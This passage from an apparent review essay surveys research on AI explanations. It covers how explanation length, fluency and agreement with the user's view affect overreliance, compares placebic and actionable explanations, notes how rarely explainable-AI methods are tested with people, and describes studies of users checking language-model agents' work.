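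The length of an explanation can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at recognising the wrong ones.

People may also judge the reasoning by whether they agree with the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed participants chains of reasoning from language models, some with planted flaws. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and those who agreed more tended to notice fewer errors. Detection was low when the flaw was a missing step, perhaps partly because people filled in the step themselves. Reading an agent's chain of thought is therefore an unreliable way for users to catch its mistakes, since they are least likely to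 read it critically when it supports what they already believed.

Links to sources can affect people differently from explanations in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises a study in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while links to sources encouraged people to accept right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. People can check an answer against a source, but an explanation from the model that gave the answer may only repeat its mistake in more detail.

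How confident the system appears can matter too. Cau and Spano compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole model in two studies, one on loan approval and one on screening job candidates. In their analysis, the AI system's confidence was the strongest predictor of accuracy and overreliance. If this holds more widely, a badly calibrated confidence score could cancel the benefit of a good explanation.

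### When checking becomes easy

Explanations can also reduce overreliance, but only if people engage with them, according to earlier research cited in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026). People may engage because the system forces them to, because they gain something by it, or because checking the explanation seems easier than doing the task.

The last of these conditions is the most useful for designers. Suppose the passenger who wants a refundable ticket would need five minutes to find the fare rules on the airline's website. If checking the agent's explanation takes as long, she may well skip the check and trust the agent. If the explanation shows her the line of the fare page that covers refunds, she can check it in a few seconds and probably will.

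An explanation that is easy to read isn't always easy to check. A traveler can read "I chose this fare because it meets all your requirements" in two seconds, but it gives her no details to verify. A loan officer might see at once from a feature attribution that income counted most, but she can't tell from this whether the applicant will repay. The research on easy checking therefore gives much stronger support to explanations that point to evidence about the answer than to those that only describe the model.

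A system can force people to engage by delaying its recommendation or asking for their own decision first. This makes them think about the case before they see the system's advice, but it is less convenient because it takes up their time. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026), a review of recent studies, describes user engagement as valuable but not without drawbacks. A busy loan officer might accept such a delay for the most doubtful applications and resent it for the rest.

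### Empty and actionable explanations

An explanation can satisfy people without telling them anything. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) calls such explanations placebic and compares them with actionable explanations, which contain new information that people can use.

In the study, 189 Americans chose the best age for people in made-up scenarios to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. The right answer depended on factors such as how long each person would live and whether they were married. Participants practised on ten scenarios, seeing the correct answer after each, and then took a test on ten more without help. During practice, one group of 63 saw only the correct answers, another also got placebic explanations and the third also got actionable ones.

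For someone who should wait until 70 to file, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The actionable explanation was that the person has a long lifespan, so they should file later to get higher monthly payments. Only the actionable explanation would help with the next scenario.

| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
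|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebic group. Its advantage over the group with no explanation was not statistically significant (p = 0.073), although the paper's abstract states that actionable explanations significantly outperformed both. The actionable group did earn significantly larger bonuses than either other group. The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error, so it rewarded close answers but treated all errors of four years or more the same.

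The advantage over no explanation was also small, at 0.35 years. When Shymanski and colleagues tested whether the placebic and no-explanation groups had performed equally well, they treated differences of less than half a year as negligible. By that standard, even the good explanations did not clearly improve performance by a meaningful amount.

The two groups that received explanations rated their satisfaction with the agent within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction was almost unrelated to how well people did. A company that chose between the two kinds of explanation by surveying its customers could therefore easily choose the one with no real content.

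This experiment tested how well explanations teach, since participants had to do the task alone afterwards. The results don't show whether people would use good explanations to reject bad advice. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and made the actionable ones match the underlying calculation, so automatically generated explanations might do worse.

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) use "actionable" more broadly, for any information people would do something with. They showed nine doctors and five teachers a mock-up of an AI system that recommended drug doses or computer science classes, and asked what they would do with the information on the screen. From the interviews, they catalogued 12 kinds of information and 60 actions.

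About 82 percent of the actions participants described were changes in their own thinking, such as comparing the output with what they already knew or thinking of other options. The rest were actions they would take with the system, such as asking for more information, or outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. The information they mentioned most often was cross-references to sources they trusted, including research papers and teaching standards. A team could use this catalogue to write down what it expects people to do with an explanation and then test whether they do it.

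But an action in this sense need not be a good one. When asked what actions they would take after seeing the model's variables, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application more." Mansi and colleagues reasonably count this as an action, since trust affects what people do next. Interviews about a mock-up can't show whether the doctor should trust the application more.

### How often researchers test explanations with people

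Most methods for explaining AI have never been tested with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that mentioned testing or feedback from people, and 128 of these, or 0.7 percent of all the papers, included a study with people.

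The figure is almost certainly too low. The search used phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", which is probably the most common name for this kind of test. Many of the 18,254 papers also don't propose a method to test. Suh and colleagues mention a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which included an evaluation with users. Saulières found a similar share for methods that explain reinforcement learning. About a fifth is therefore a better guess for papers that present a new method, which is still low for a field meant to help people understand AI.

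The tests researchers do run are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Some papers only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare its explanation with one that was obviously worse.

Even in medicine, where bad advice to doctors can harm patients, studies of explanations are often small. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 studies with users. They had 34.5 participants on average, and half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. If adding explanations to a prediction brings a benefit of only 0.09 standard deviations, a study would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A study with 16 people could detect only a huge effect, and would probably exaggerate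 any effect it reported.

Nearly all the studies involved people with medical training. Only three looked at how people with a particular health condition responded to explanations, so there is very little evidence on how explanations affect patients.

The studies are also hard to compare because researchers use different names for the same quality and the same name for different qualities. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues therefore ignored the names and sorted the measurements by the questions asked or the data recorded. Without this step, a reader could mistake a study of how pleasant an explanation was to read for evidence that doctors understood it.

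Many researchers use automatic measures to avoid recruiting people. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that introduce or use such measures and sorts the measures into 41 groups. These cover qualities such as how short an explanation is, how closely it matches the model (its faithfulness) and whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Automatic measures are cheaper than user studies and better at assessing faithfulness. If a heat map highlights a strange part of an image, a person looking at it can't tell whether the explanation is faulty or the model really used that part.

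Automatic measures can't show whether an explanation helps anyone. An explanation could score perfectly on faithfulness and still be unreadable, or its accuracy could lead people to trust the model on cases the model gets wrong. A new method therefore needs both automatic tests and tests with people. Researchers should run the automatic ones first, since there is little point in asking people to rely on an explanation that misdescribes the model.

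### Studies of people using language-model agents

Few studies have tested explanations of current language-model agents on people, and some of those are very small. Vineis and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied execution traces to find out why an agent failed, not to explain its decisions to users. In their own study, people rated the explanations but did not use them to decide whether to accept an agent's work.

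*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a computer for its user. In the first, participants checked the agent's work using its existing trace. They found this slow and cumbersome, and missed small errors with serious consequences. The second study tried three ways of summarising the trace: a flowchart, a version with citations and a summary of the task's specification. In the third, a new interface based on these results helped people find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. With so few people, the true size of this effect is very uncertain.

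*HANSEL* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that browse the web. It collects evidence from the pages an agent visited and lets the user explore it instead of reading the agent's own explanation. This might help because the 96 runs in its dataset averaged about 12 steps and 5 pages, which is more than most people would want to go through to check one answer. In a user study, people checked the agent's work more efficiently with the evidence.

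Both results fit the earlier finding that people check more when checking is easy, but they concern speed, and an interface that helps people finish sooner doesn't necessarily help them catch more mistakes. If the passenger approves a ticket in ten seconds instead of a minute, the interface has helped her only if she would still notice the missing refund terms.

The design of *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) could settle such questions. The study inserts a known error into a model's reasoning and asks people which step, if any, is wrong. It then asks separately how far they would rely on the reasoning and whether they would verify it. Researchers can therefore check whether the people who trust the reasoning are the ones who saw a sound version. The outcomes still overlap somewhat, because one of the three questions about trust asks how easy the reasoning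 was to understand.

### Whether the trust is warranted

DARPA's programme aimed to help users "appropriately trust" AI systems, and companies often give trust as a reason for offering explanations. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a reliable but weak correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. At that size, differences in explainability account for about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

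The result shows that people tend to trust explainable systems slightly more, but not whether that trust is warranted. An explanation that made people trust a faulty model would raise the correlation just as much as one that made them trust a good model. Experiments that separate right from wrong advice are more relevant, and several found that explanations raised trust or reliance in both cases. The claim that explanations generally build warranted trust is therefore not well supported. If anything, recent evidence on fluent explanations from language models suggests the opposite.

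Defenders of explanation reasonably reply that many of these experiments tested explanations that couldn't have helped. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes this argument by reanalysing two earlier studies. It estimates how well an ideal decision-maker could do using only the answers people gave on their own, and how well it could do with the information in the explanations as well. The difference is the most that the explanations could add.

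In the first study, people had to spot deceptive text, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the second, they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations helped little. The reanalysis found that the explanations in the second study contained hardly any useful information beyond what people's own answers reflected. This makes sense, since most people can tell that a review is positive without seeing its positive words highlighted, but few know which features of a text suggest it is deceptive.

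The practical advice is to test people without explanations first to see where they go wrong, and then choose explanations that provide what they lack. For example, a loan officer who already looks closely at income gains nothing from an explanation that cites it, but she might gain a lot from one that points out a debt she tends to overlook.

This reply explains some of the disappointing averages, but not all of the harm. An explanation with no new information should leave people's decisions unchanged, yet in some experiments such explanations seem to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad. If the benefit does come from new information about the case, the officer might do just as well with a note about the debt that is unrelated to how the model reached its decision. So faithfulness may matter less than relevance for improving decisions, although it still matters to an auditor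 or to an applicant who wants to contest the result.

Explanations might also have benefits that a single session can't show. The 2025 paper *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* argues for studying what people learn from working with AI. A loan officer who saw explanations for a year and later found out which borrowers repaid could learn that the model is unreliable about self-employed people. She could then ignore its advice on them without reading another explanation. Most of the experiments above don't give people enough time or feedback to learn this way.

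People could also learn about their own limits from explanations. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* reports evidence that explanations that make clear how the model's reasoning differs from the person's can help people judge their own abilities and decide what to delegate. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes a good way to test this. In two experiments, domain experts made a series of predictions with money at stake and could delegate any of them to an AI system. Some of the experts first received an explanation of the system's general logic. This design measures whether people know when to use the system at all. That matters more with an agent than with a credit score, because the user often has to decide what to delegate before the agent has produced anything to check.
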